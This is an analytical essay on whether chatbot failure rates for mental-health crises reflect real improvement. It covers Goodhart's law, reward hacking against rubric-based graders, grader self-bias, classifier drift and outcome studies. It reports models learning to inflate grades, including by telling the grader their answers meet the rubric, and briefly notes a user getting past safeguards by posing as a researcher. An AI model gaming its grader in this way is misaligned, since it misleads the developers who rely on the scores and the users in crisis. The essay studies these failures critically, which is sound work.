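Suppose a developer changes only the model and keeps the same detection classifier and grader. If the failure rate then falls, the replies must have changed. They may be better, or they may only contain more of what the grader looks for.

In an invented example, clinicians read 100 replies to people in crisis and judge 30 bad. The grader flags 27 of the 30, because those 27 give no crisis line, and it flags none of the good replies. The developer then retrains the model until every reply includes a crisis line. Clinicians read 100 new replies and still judge 24 bad, but the grader flags only 3. Some of the 24 lecture the person, and others ignore what the person wrote and end with a phone number.

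| | Before retraining | After retraining | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad replies, according to clinicians | 30 | 24 | −20% |
| Bad replies, according to the grader | 27 | 3 | −89% |
| Sensitivity of the grader | 90% (27 of 30) | 12.5% (3 of 24) | |

The developer could truthfully announce that its measured failure rate had fallen by 89%. The grader was unchanged, but its accuracy had depended on the old model leaving out the crisis line when it replied badly. Correcting the count of 3 with the old sensitivity of 0.9 still gives only about 3 bad replies, when there are 24.

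The developer therefore has to validate the grader again on each new model's replies, including those the grader passed. Checking only the flagged replies wouldn't reveal the missed failures, because every flag is correct both before and after retraining. The grader passed 97 replies, 21 of which are bad. If clinicians read 20 of those 97 at random, the chance that they find no bad reply is below 1%.

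Graders can also lose accuracy when the material changes for other reasons. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of self-improving AI agents, describes a grader that its developers tuned on a small part of a test suite until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full suite, agreement fell to 51.9%.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a goal and the metric that stands in for it. For crisis replies, the goal is a reply that helps the person, and the metric is the grade.

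The regressional variant arises because a grade reflects the reply's quality plus some error, so choosing the highest grades also selects for errors in the reply's favor. If the model writes sixteen replies to a suicidal message and the developer trains it on the one with the best grade, that reply is probably better than average, but the grader has probably overrated it too. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, only half of the reply's apparent advantage is real on average. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable, since no metric is exact. It is also fairly mild, because under these assumptions a better grade still means a better reply on average.

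In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the metric into a range where it no longer tracks the goal as it did before. Among a model's ordinary replies, those with more coping steps may be more helpful, and the grader may reward the extra steps. A model trained on that reward could give twelve breathing and grounding exercises to someone too panicked to read past the second.

The causal variant arises when someone acts on the metric without affecting whatever linked it to the goal. In the invented example, crisis lines and good replies used to go together because both depended on the model detecting that the person was in danger. Training the model to add a crisis line to every reply raises the grade but doesn't make the model better at detecting danger. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher changing students' grades without teaching them anything more.

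The adversarial variant involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect", named after a story from colonial India in which people supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. At a chatbot company, a product team that needs a passing score to launch might pick training conversations that closely resemble the test. A model might learn to add a sentence saying that its reply follows crisis-care guidelines, if the grader rewards such sentences. The model could learn this without intending to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever earns a higher grade. That last case could equally be called causal, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants often occur together.

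The harm depends on how heavily the developer optimises the metric and on the metric's errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when further optimisation is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the metric is very far from the goal. If the grader hugely overrates a few rare kinds of reply, heavy optimisation is likely to make the chatbot produce them. In the invented example the replies improved, so neither form had set in yet.

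### One taxonomy for teaching and grading

Because OpenAI trains and tracks its model with the same taxonomies, the model and the grader can be wrong about the same things. Suppose a taxonomy doesn't say that a reply to a suicidal person may need to ask whether they have pills or a weapon within reach. The ideal replies then leave the question out, the model learns to leave it out, and the grader doesn't penalize the omission. If clinicians rate replies using the same taxonomy, they may miss the omission too. Clinicians in OpenAI's network wrote ideal replies and rated replies from different models, though OpenAI doesn't say whether the same people did both.

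Suppose 10% of the retrained model's replies have a serious fault. If the grader misses 10% of those faults at random, then 1% of all replies have a fault that it missed. But if the faults and the grader's errors both come from the same gap in the taxonomy, the grader misses every fault, and that share rises to 10% of all replies.

Grading more replies doesn't solve the problem. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grade as the sum of true quality, a bias and random noise. The noise averages out over thousands of replies, but the bias remains. In this account, reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias while true quality stays flat or falls. The developer sees only the total, so a larger test would give a more precise estimate of quality and bias combined, without separating them.

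### Experiments on models trained against graders

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a score can diverge from the goal it is meant to measure. Human ratings would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model (a model that scores replies) in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies by which one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on these labels, optimised replies for the proxy's score, and then checked how the gold model scored those replies.

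The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score climbed and then fell. This happened both when the researchers used reinforcement learning, which updates a model to earn higher scores, and when they simply had a model write n replies and kept the one the proxy liked best. For the simpler method, the gold score closely followed the formula

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the optimised replies have moved from the original model's. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The coefficient α stands for the early benefit and β for the damage that builds up later. The benefit peaks at d = α/2β and has disappeared completely at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

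Proxies that were larger or trained on more data held up better. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in the gold score mainly to the extremal variant, since regressional error alone would only have slowed the rise. They thought their models were too weak for the adversarial variant and warned that the curves might not hold for more capable ones. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later research found a similar rise and fall in methods that use no reward model. Neither finding involved the needs of actual people, and the gold score that stood for the truth in the 2022 experiment came from a model.

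Crisis graders generally apply a written rubric instead. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI studied this arrangement using medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to satisfy rubrics made up of separate criteria. A weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, decided which criteria an answer met in some runs, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, decided in others. Every 25 training steps, three frontier models from different companies regraded the answers with the same rubrics.

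Mahmoud and colleagues then measured how often all three outside graders rejected criteria that the training grader had begun to credit since the previous check. With the weak grader, the rejected share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% for medicine and between 19% and 28% for science, with no upward trend. The weak grader's problem could not be foreseen from its agreement with the outside graders on the untrained model's answers, which was about 83% in medicine.

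The graders wrongly gave credit in 53,447 cases, through three types of mistake. In 36% of these cases, the answer met only some parts of a criterion that had several. In another 35%, the grader inferred something the answer didn't say, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the required one. If a crisis rubric required a reply to ask about suicidal thoughts and offer a crisis line, the first type of mistake would let a reply pass for offering the crisis line alone. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same.

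Training with a stronger grader did not fix the faults in the rubric itself. When the outside graders used the rubric, they preferred the model trained with the strong grader over the untrained model on 85.8% of medical prompts, but when they judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

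Mahmoud and colleagues point to the rubrics as a possible explanation. In these, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or avoiding something undesirable. A list of things to include is easier to write than a list of all the ways an answer can go wrong. The same is probably true of crisis replies, where "gives a crisis line" is easier to specify than "doesn't make the person feel dismissed". OpenAI's taxonomies do describe undesired behaviour, but the company hasn't published how much that counts towards the score.

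The study's outside graders are also language models and may share some of the training graders' errors, although each agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once and did not test crisis conversations. Still, on OpenAI's HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader also peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong grader kept improving to the end.

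*OPD Before RL* (2026) contains a cruder example, close to the adversarial variant. Its trained models learned to tell the grader that their answers were correct or met the rubric. The researchers searched for such answers by key phrase and had another model regrade them, with instructions to quote supporting text for each criterion. The mean score for these answers fell from 0.83 to 0.42, a result that can't be extended to all the models' answers.

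The best warning sign in these studies is two graders' scores diverging during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends grading the same replies every 20 training steps with both the training grader and a stronger one from another model family. If the training grader always scores replies slightly too high, all its scores will be higher, but that constant error couldn't make them rise during training while the other grader's fall. A chatbot developer could run this check on crisis replies at modest cost.

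### Would another grader give a different result?

A company's grader may also favour the company's own models, though the evidence is mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated self-bias after allowing for the quality of the answers. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high, two weaker Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that found graders favour their own model family even when they use a rubric, and other research showing that naive comparisons can mistake real differences in quality for bias.

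*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a way to separate self-preference from mistakes on hard questions. A grader may choose its own wrong answer simply because the question is too hard for it. The paper therefore compares how often the grader does this with how often it chooses an equally poor answer from another model of similar ability, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

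Suppose a company's grader is too lenient on the company's models. The measured relative reduction in failures will still be correct if the grader misses the same proportion of failures in the old and new versions, but too large if it misses the same number. For example, if the true failure rate falls from 20% to 10% and the grader misses five percentage points each time, the measured rate falls from 15% to 5%, a reduction of 67% instead of 50%.

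*HealthBench-Psych* offers evidence in the developers' favour. It collected replies from 20 models to 610 mental-health conversations from HealthBench and graded every reply with three models from different companies: GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The three graders ranked the 20 models almost identically. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, ranged from 0.926 to 0.947. Any two graders therefore disagreed about the order of only five to seven of the 190 possible pairs of models.

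Some graders were stricter than others. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored replies 0.077 above the overall average of 0.524, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them 0.045 below. Before the researchers corrected for this, Gemini appeared to favour its own family by 0.122 and Claude appeared to disfavour its own by 0.059. After the correction, self-preference was indistinguishable from zero for all three graders.

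Even the relative improvement was similar under each grader. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.5, the gap to a perfect score shrank by 22%, 23% or 24%. If the same is true of OpenAI's crisis tests, replacing its grader with a competitor's would hardly change the reduction it reports.

But agreement on rankings doesn't show that the rates are accurate. In the invented example with the crisis line, the grader and the clinicians both rank the new model above the old one, but the grader reports 3 bad replies where the clinicians find 24. In HealthBench-Psych, the models' average scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.63, so most of them were easy to rank correctly.

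The three graders also applied the same rubrics, so anything the rubrics leave out is missing from all three sets of scores. The study did not compare a model before and after training against one of these graders, and it was after such training that Mahmoud and colleagues saw the scores diverge. Only 19 of the 610 conversations were mainly about suicide or self-harm.

### When better replies change what the classifier finds

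Retraining can also change which conversations the detection classifier flags, if the classifier reads the whole conversation. Suppose a user writes that the neighbours are sending signals through the radio. The old model agrees and speculates about what the signals mean, so the conversation fills up with delusional material and the classifier flags it. The new model does neither, so the conversation contains one odd sentence among ordinary ones, and the classifier may miss it. The reported prevalence then falls, although users are just as unwell.

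This may distort the failure rate as well. In another invented example, 1,000 users show signs of a delusion, and the classifier is most likely to notice when the model echoes them:

| Type of reply | Chance of being flagged | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echoes the delusion (bad) | 90% | 400 | 50 |
| Ignores the signs (bad) | 50% | 100 | 350 |
| Responds well | 70% | 500 | 600 |

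Bad replies fall by 20%, from 500 to 400, but the failure rate among flagged conversations falls by 36%, from 54% to 34%, even with a perfect grader. The rate falls further because retraining has replaced some conspicuous failures with ones that are harder to detect. The number of flagged conversations also drops by 16%, from 760 to 640.

If retraining makes the model mention a suicide hotline more often, the classifier could instead flag more conversations, because a hotline in the reply is a strong clue that the conversation is about suicide. OpenAI's post doesn't say whether its classifier reads ChatGPT's replies along with the users' messages.

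A developer can avoid part of the problem by classifying conversations based on the users' messages. *HealthBench-Psych* selected its conversations this way, using the chatbot's earlier turns only as context and excluding the reply being tested. In real traffic, the chatbot can still affect the classification, because what people write next depends on how it has just answered them. Classifying each conversation based only on the user's opening message would remove that influence, but it would miss every crisis that emerges later.

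### Does the gap in OpenAI's figures show Goodhart's law at work?

In OpenAI's October 2025 results, failures fell more on the automated tests than in clinicians' ratings in all three areas, though for self-harm the gap was small (61% against 52%). Goodhart's law is a plausible explanation, since the model may have become better at satisfying the grader than at satisfying clinicians, but other explanations fit the same numbers.

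The tests compared the retrained model with the August GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, but this difference probably can't explain the gap in psychosis and mania on its own. If the automated test's 89% reduction were correct for the conversations the clinicians read, GPT-4o would have had to fail about 82% less often than the August GPT-5 for the clinicians to find a reduction of only 39%. But GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on OpenAI's own measure.

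However, the clinicians read different conversations. OpenAI had built the new automated tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which by itself tends to exaggerate the next model's improvement. The clinicians may also have applied a stricter standard than the graders, which can produce a smaller percentage reduction without any gaming.

The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, and their disagreement could also have made the reduction they measured smaller. Two raters who are each right 85% of the time, with independent errors, would agree about 75% of the time. If a model's true failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, as on the automated test for psychosis and mania, such raters would record a fall from about 66% to 21%, which is a 69% reduction instead of 89%.

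The same calculation reduces the 94% for emotional reliance to about 66%, and the 61% for self-harm to about 32%, which is less than the 52% the clinicians found. So noisy ratings could explain all of the gap for self-harm and some of it in the other two areas. But the 85% accuracy is only a guess, and OpenAI may have reduced the noise by combining several clinicians' ratings of each reply.

Clinicians could score the same replies as the grader. If the grader caught 90% of the replies clinicians judged bad in August but only half of those in October, retraining would have improved the grades more than the replies. If it caught 90% in both months, the gap would have to come from something else, such as the choice of conversations or the older baseline.

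## Do fewer failing replies mean fewer people harmed?

If clinicians re-scored ChatGPT's replies and agreed that failures had fallen by 65%, OpenAI would know that the chatbot was answering people in crisis better by clinical standards. The company still wouldn't know whether fewer of those people attempted suicide, lost touch with reality or withdrew from their friends.

A reply affects those outcomes through what the person does next. A good reply could lead someone to call a crisis line, tell a sister or ask a friend to look after their pills, and that step could make an attempt less likely. Developers measure the reply, and researchers have measured parts of the next step, mostly among search-engine users and small groups of volunteers. Other researchers have studied whether crisis lines reduce suicide, with conflicting results. In their systematic review, *Generative AI Chatbot Responses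 to Suicide and Self-Harm*, Kelly, Franz and colleagues (2026) call for research on how chatbots' replies affect clinical outcomes in the short and long term.

Until someone does that research, reply compliance is a surrogate outcome, something measured in place of the outcome of interest. Medical researchers often use surrogates because they are quicker to measure. The first studies of a new treatment typically target surrogates and help researchers plan larger trials that measure survival (McCredie and Scales, 2016, *Surrogate endpoints and competing risk of death in cardiac arrest research*). The danger is that researchers stop before running those larger trials.

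### The heart-drug trial

People who have had a heart attack often develop extra heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, a paper on the philosophy of commercially funded research, explains that these extra beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping properly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors had reason to expect that the drugs would save lives.

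The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators had recruited 2,309 heart-attack survivors by March 1989, all with at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. They first gave the patients one or more of three drugs and checked the effect with a portable monitor. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 patients (75%), whom the investigators then randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo. The comparison therefore included only patients in whom treatment was known to improve the surrogate, the extra beats.

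Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), against 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. If they had measured only irregular heartbeats, the drugs would have looked like a success. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

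Patients with more extra heartbeats were more likely to die, but CAST showed that this correlation wasn't enough to make extra beats a valid surrogate for death. To validate a surrogate, researchers have to show that changes in it predict changes in the outcome across different interventions. The same requirement applies to grades of chatbot replies, though CAST doesn't suggest that better-graded replies kill people.

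For chatbots, this would mean testing several changes, such as a retrained model, a redesigned crisis banner and a rule that sends sensitive conversations to another model. Each test would need a comparison group and would measure both failing replies and an outcome such as suicide attempts. If changes that cut failures by 20%, 40% and 60% cut attempts by about 5%, 10% and 15%, a developer could reasonably forecast the benefit of a further 50% cut in failures. That forecast would not be justified if one of the changes cut failures by 60% without reducing attempts. The relationship might also hold for retraining but not for a filter that ends the conversation, because the two affect people differently.

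Some harm may not be visible in any single reply, so a grader could pass every reply in a conversation that harms the user. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) describes users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and others who lose sleep or withdraw from people even though the chatbot never writes anything overtly unsafe.

### How users may react

A person who mentions suicide and gets a lecture may not mention it again. The classifier would then flag fewer conversations, and reported prevalence would fall. The failure rate would fall too if the people who stopped mentioning suicide were the ones the chatbot had served worst.

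The evidence that safer replies lead people to hide things from a chatbot is indirect. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, write that many people avoid disclosing suicidal thoughts because they fear involuntary hospitalisation. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental-health crisis, and 33% of them did so because they feared people would judge them. Someone who chose a chatbot for that reason might well hide things from it once it started to react as they feared a person would. But the survey didn't cover whether safer replies had led anyone to do this.

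Users may also present a request as fiction or research. If the classifier then misses the conversation, a harmful reply isn't counted in the failure rate. If the classifier flags it, the grader may still accept the reply as help with a story. Researchers have tried such requests in simulated tests, but evidence from real users is harder to find. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an autobiographical essay by the writer Django Ellenhorn, who, while suicidal, got past a chatbot's safeguards by claiming to be a student doing research. His account doesn't show how common this is.

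People may also leave for a different chatbot. Suppose 1,000 people in crisis use a developer's product and 200 get a harmful reply, a failure rate of 20%. The developer retrains the model so that it refuses 100 of those 200, and all 100 go to a competitor that gives them what they wanted. The developer now has 100 failures among 900 users, or 11%, and can report a 44% reduction in its failure rate. But 200 people still received a harmful reply from one chatbot or the other.

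People in crisis can use other chatbots. About a third of the people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed had used something other than ChatGPT in the crisis they described. This isn't evidence that refusals make people switch. We can't tell from one company's logs whether they do, because a user who has moved to another chatbot looks the same there as one who feels better.

*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) offers some evidence on whether an intrusive response drives people away. The participants were volunteers from online research panels who used a mental-health chatbot called Sona. When they reported thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead, they immediately saw a message with crisis-line details, and a clinician then tried to phone them. In the first phase, clinicians never reached 56 people, but 48 (86%) of them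 talked to Sona again and 17 were still active at least 30 days later. In the second phase, 55 of 99 unreached people (56%) came back. Many people therefore tolerated the intrusion, but the study had no comparison group to show how many would have stayed without it. Continued use also doesn't mean that they stayed candid.

Finally, a scripted referral may alienate the person it is meant to help, even though it lowers the failure rate because the grader gives credit for the crisis line. *Suicide-related internet use of mental health patients* cites earlier research in which formal online help seemed too impersonal to suicidal people and sometimes left them feeling hopeless. In *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort*, an audit of 28 patients at a Nigerian clinic, three reported that their suicidal thoughts had worsened after a chatbot exchange that felt rejecting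 or invalidating. Three patients' recollections are very weak evidence, and something other than a scripted referral could have felt like rejection. Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* suggests that a chatbot's withdrawal "may land as rejection", but this is conjecture about users based on an analysis of replies.

### Do people follow a referral?

Automatic referrals have been used longest in search engines, which began adding helpline notices to suicide-related results in 2010. In *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019) examined Bing and Google searches from 2016 and 2017. Of the people who clicked on a notice, 38.6% later made another suicide-related search, compared with 40.1% of those who didn't click, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

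People who click may differ from people who don't, so Cheng and Yom-Tov also compared the two search engines in Hong Kong and Taiwan, where Google displayed notices and Bing did not. They found no significant difference in later searches either. But even gaps of about five percentage points were not statistically significant, so the comparison could have missed a useful effect. The logs also omit anyone who read the number on the screen and dialled it.

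Later searches are a poor proxy for harm. People who had searched for "kill myself" were less likely than others to search for suicide methods in the following week. Cheng and Yom-Tov suggest that these people may have found what they were looking for or harmed themselves. A chatbot developer faces the same ambiguity when a user in crisis stops writing.

Referrals can work better than this. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, a randomised trial, placed advertisements among the results of suicide-related searches, and a high number of people called the national hotline from the page the advertisement led to. Many engaged with the advertisement even though a hotline banner probably already appeared above it. The way a referral is presented therefore seems to matter, as Saltz and Leibowicz also argue. They cite research on adolescents with depression or anxiety in which a "warm handoff",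 where a provider personally connects a patient to further care, worked significantly better than an electronic referral.

Many chatbot users are initially reluctant to call a helpline. Of the 53 people in Ajmani and colleagues' survey, 52.8% had never tried one, and only three said they were often or always likely to. Yet many took a positive step after talking to the chatbot, such as turning to a friend, and 79% were satisfied with the conversation. Ajmani and colleagues recruited through a mental-health charity's website and newsletter, so their sample probably favored people with good experiences and could not include anyone who had died.

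Clinicians in the Sona study began their outreach an average of about 11 minutes after an alert, but they often failed to reach the person. In the first phase, they reached 25 of 81 people (31%). They emailed crisis resources to the other 56, and two acknowledged the message. In the second phase, with text messages and longer staffing hours, they reached 73 of 172 people (42%). A developer that counted each referral as a success would have reported 253 successes, although clinicians reached 98 people.

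Researchers also disagree about how many lives a crisis line saves once people call it. The United States replaced its ten-digit hotline number with the short code 988 in 2022, and calls more than doubled, according to Scientific American. Shastri (2026) reports in *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* that a study found nearly 4,400 fewer suicides among teenagers and young adults than projected over the next two and a half years. But Hansen, Kannan and Zhang (2026) found in *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health* that states with the largest gaps in hotline capacity substantially improved their answer rates but had no detectable fall in suicide deaths. The study's estimates were precise enough to rule out even modest short-run reductions.

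The two studies make different comparisons. A projection from past trends can't separate the hotline's effect from the effects of everything else that changed after 2022. A comparison between states would miss a benefit that every state shared, such as a number that is easier to remember. The youth study also concerns the age group that took up 988 most. Until researchers reconcile these results, a developer can't calculate lives saved from the number of referrals.

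### Evidence on benefit and harm

Trials of mental-health chatbots mostly don't test whether fewer failing replies mean fewer people harmed. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of earlier reviews, covers programs designed to relieve symptoms, from scripted decision trees to AI. Glasner and colleagues cite a handful of studies suggesting that generative tools built for this purpose can improve symptoms and well-being. A good result for such a program would not show that a general assistant does less harm after its developer retrains it.

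The Sona study shows why a comparison group matters. Among people who had reported suicidal thoughts and answered the questionnaire again after 30 days, 22 of 47 in the first phase and 45 of 83 in the second no longer reported any. Some would have improved anyway, since the study had selected them at a bad moment. Glasner and colleagues did not aim to test whether their procedure helped.

Some evidence of harm comes from medical records. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental-health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients (0.013%) with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their symptoms. In 18 of the 28, the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms. Seventeen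 of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 psychotic patients whose notes mentioned only neutral chatbot uses, such as looking up recipes.

The difference could mean that people are especially vulnerable early in the illness, as Bergson and colleagues suggest. It could also arise because clinicians ask new patients more about recent habits, or because people in a first episode seek out a chatbot when they don't yet have a psychiatrist. Of the 28 cases, 24 came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, but so did more than half of the study period, and chatbot use was growing throughout. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't establish causation.

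They also write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's figures for psychosis and mania, but the numbers measure different things. Their figure is the share of patients, over more than three years, whose notes describe a chatbot making psychosis worse. OpenAI's figures count possible signs of psychosis or mania, whether or not ChatGPT contributed.

An earlier Danish study searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found notes compatible with harm from chatbots for 38 patients and notes of seemingly constructive use for 32. Its senior researcher, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, concludes in Aarhus University's *New research* that chatbots are risky for people with severe mental illness. That may be sensible clinical advice, but the records contain only what patients happened to mention and staff wrote down, so researchers can't use them to calculate a rate of harm or tell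 whether a new model lowered it.

Other research does not establish whether heavy chatbot use makes people ill or people use chatbots more as they become ill. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, finds that problematic use correlates with mental-health symptoms. In *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, Korean psychiatrists tended to describe limited use as helpful and associated heavy use with worse symptoms. *The Parallel Consultation* (2026), a review of patients' use of language models, concludes that existing reports can suggest mechanisms for "AI psychosis" but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen it.

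Families suing AI companies do make causal claims, alleging that a chatbot led a relative to suicide or supported them in it. A chat log can prove that the chatbot supplied dangerous information or discouraged someone from seeking help, and it can make the family's account of a death more credible. But it can't show what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found at least three reported suicides or attempts in which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had contributed, and it advises caution with accounts from news stories.

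Sophie Rottenberg's case shows that a user can die by suicide even when a chatbot's replies meet a grader's criteria. NPR, citing the chat log, reports that when she told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, it advised her to seek professional help, make a safety plan and contact 988. A grader looking for those elements would have found them. Nobody knows whether she contacted 988, and her therapist didn't know she was suicidal. Her mother believes that without the chatbot, Sophie would have confided more in the people around her and might still be alive. If so, even replies that satisfied a rubric did harm by replacing those conversations. But without the chatbot, she might have told no one.

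### Failures that matter in themselves

One can object that a company shouldn't need a clinical trial before it stops its chatbot from encouraging suicide. Encouraging suicide or explaining a method is wrong even if the person survives, as it would be for a doctor. A developer that makes such replies rarer has done something good, even if a later study doesn't find that fewer people were harmed.

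There is also evidence on outcomes for withholding information about suicide methods. Cheng and Yom-Tov cite systematic reviews that found restricting access to the means of suicide, "physically and cognitively", to be crucial to prevention. Someone refused by a chatbot may find the same information elsewhere, just as someone stopped by a barrier on one bridge may go to another, but the reviews still favour restriction.

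This moral argument is right about the worst replies, but OpenAI's failure rate also includes lesser failures, some of which clinicians disagree about. A 65% reduction might come mostly from replies that now mention a crisis line, while the number that describe a method stays the same. To rely on the moral argument, a developer would have to report the worst failures separately. For lesser failures, such as too little warmth or a missing referral, the case for the standard depends on whether meeting it helps people.

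### Measuring outcomes

The most direct method a developer could use is to ask a random sample of consenting users about their mood, suicidal thoughts and contact with other people, then ask them again a month later. If half of the users in crisis still had suicidal thoughts after a month under the old model, a study would need answers from about 1,560 of these users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45% under the new one. ChatGPT has more than enough users for a study of that size.

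The main statistical problem is that many people don't answer follow-up questions. In the first phase of the Sona study, 81 people had reported suicidal thoughts. After 30 days, 25 still had them, 22 did not, and 34 never answered, so the true share with continuing thoughts could be anywhere from 31% to 73%. Those who don't answer may also be worse off than those who do. In the second phase, only one person told clinicians of current suicidal thoughts during the assessment. That person had concrete plans, and had ignored the clinicians' calls, emails and texts a month earlier.

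A company that runs a survey also has to have a clinician available in case someone answers that they are planning suicide. Inviting only users whom the classifier has flagged would reveal that the company had singled them out, possibly to a parent or partner who shares the device. Inviting a random sample of all users would avoid this but reach few people in crisis.

Referral uptake is easier to measure. The chatbot could give a dedicated link or phone number, and the crisis line could return only the total number of calls, with no names. The total would miss people who dial the ordinary number, and a small total for one town or age group could identify someone. The developer should also divide calls by the number of people in crisis, because a chatbot that refers everyone to the crisis line will generate more calls, but not necessarily more from people who need it. Even an accurate count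 wouldn't show what happened on the phone or include people who told a friend instead.

Linking chat histories to medical records or death registers would come closer to measuring harm, and Bergson and colleagues call for prospective studies that include chat logs. Linking them would combine two extremely sensitive sets of data, and Saltz and Leibowicz note that chatbots lack privacy protections equivalent to those for American health records. Consent is therefore essential, and an independent body could match the data so that the developer never sees the medical records. But people who agree may be less distressed, or less wary of institutions, than those who refuse. Hospital visits are also hard to classify, because a visit can mean that someone got worse or finally sought help.

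Deaths are unambiguous but rare. If one in 1,000 participants would die by suicide within a year, a trial would need about 350,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction. Few linkage studies could recruit that many volunteers, so emergency treatment for self-harm would be a more practical outcome to measure.

A staggered rollout can provide the comparison group that all these measures need. The developer gives the new model to a random half of accounts first and to the rest some weeks later, and compares outcomes in the meantime. OpenAI already runs online experiments with new models. The comparison has to include everyone assigned to each half, or everyone flagged before the rollout began. If only people flagged afterwards were included, the new model could alter the result by changing who mentions suicide or whom the classifier flags.

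Delaying a model that is probably safer needs an ethical justification. The delay is easier to justify when the versions differ in how they phrase a referral. If the old version is known to give out methods of self-harm, the developer should replace it for everyone at once. If the developer released the new model by region instead of by account, researchers could use public health statistics without reading anyone's chats. But those statistics also count people who never use the chatbot, which could hide a real effect. Outcomes may also not change within a few weeks, and over a longer period the developer will probably have replaced both models.

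## What can a fixed evaluation set show?

Outcome studies take months, but a developer may have to decide within days whether to release a new model, so it relies on offline evaluations. A fixed evaluation set keeps the prepared conversations, the rubric and the grader's version the same, so the developer can compare each model with the one before. A better score then can't be due to a change in how users write or to a new detection classifier. The comparison still depends on how the developer chose the conversations.

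### Choosing prompts that an old model failed

OpenAI built its tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly. A company that wants to fix its product should collect such cases, but using them to compare models favours almost any new model over the existing ones.

Suppose models A and B each fail on 10 of 100 prompts, and five of those prompts are the same for both. Both models have the same failure rate. If the developer builds its test from the ten prompts that A failed, A fails all ten and B fails five, so the developer can announce that B has halved the failure rate. The test leaves out the other five prompts that B failed. A test built from B's failures would make A look better.

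A worse model can look like an improvement if the test contains only prompts that the older model failed. Suppose model A fails on 10 of 100 prompts, and those ten become the test. If model B fails on 15 of the 100, including six of A's ten, the test would show a 40% reduction in failures, although B fails 50% more often than A across all 100 prompts.

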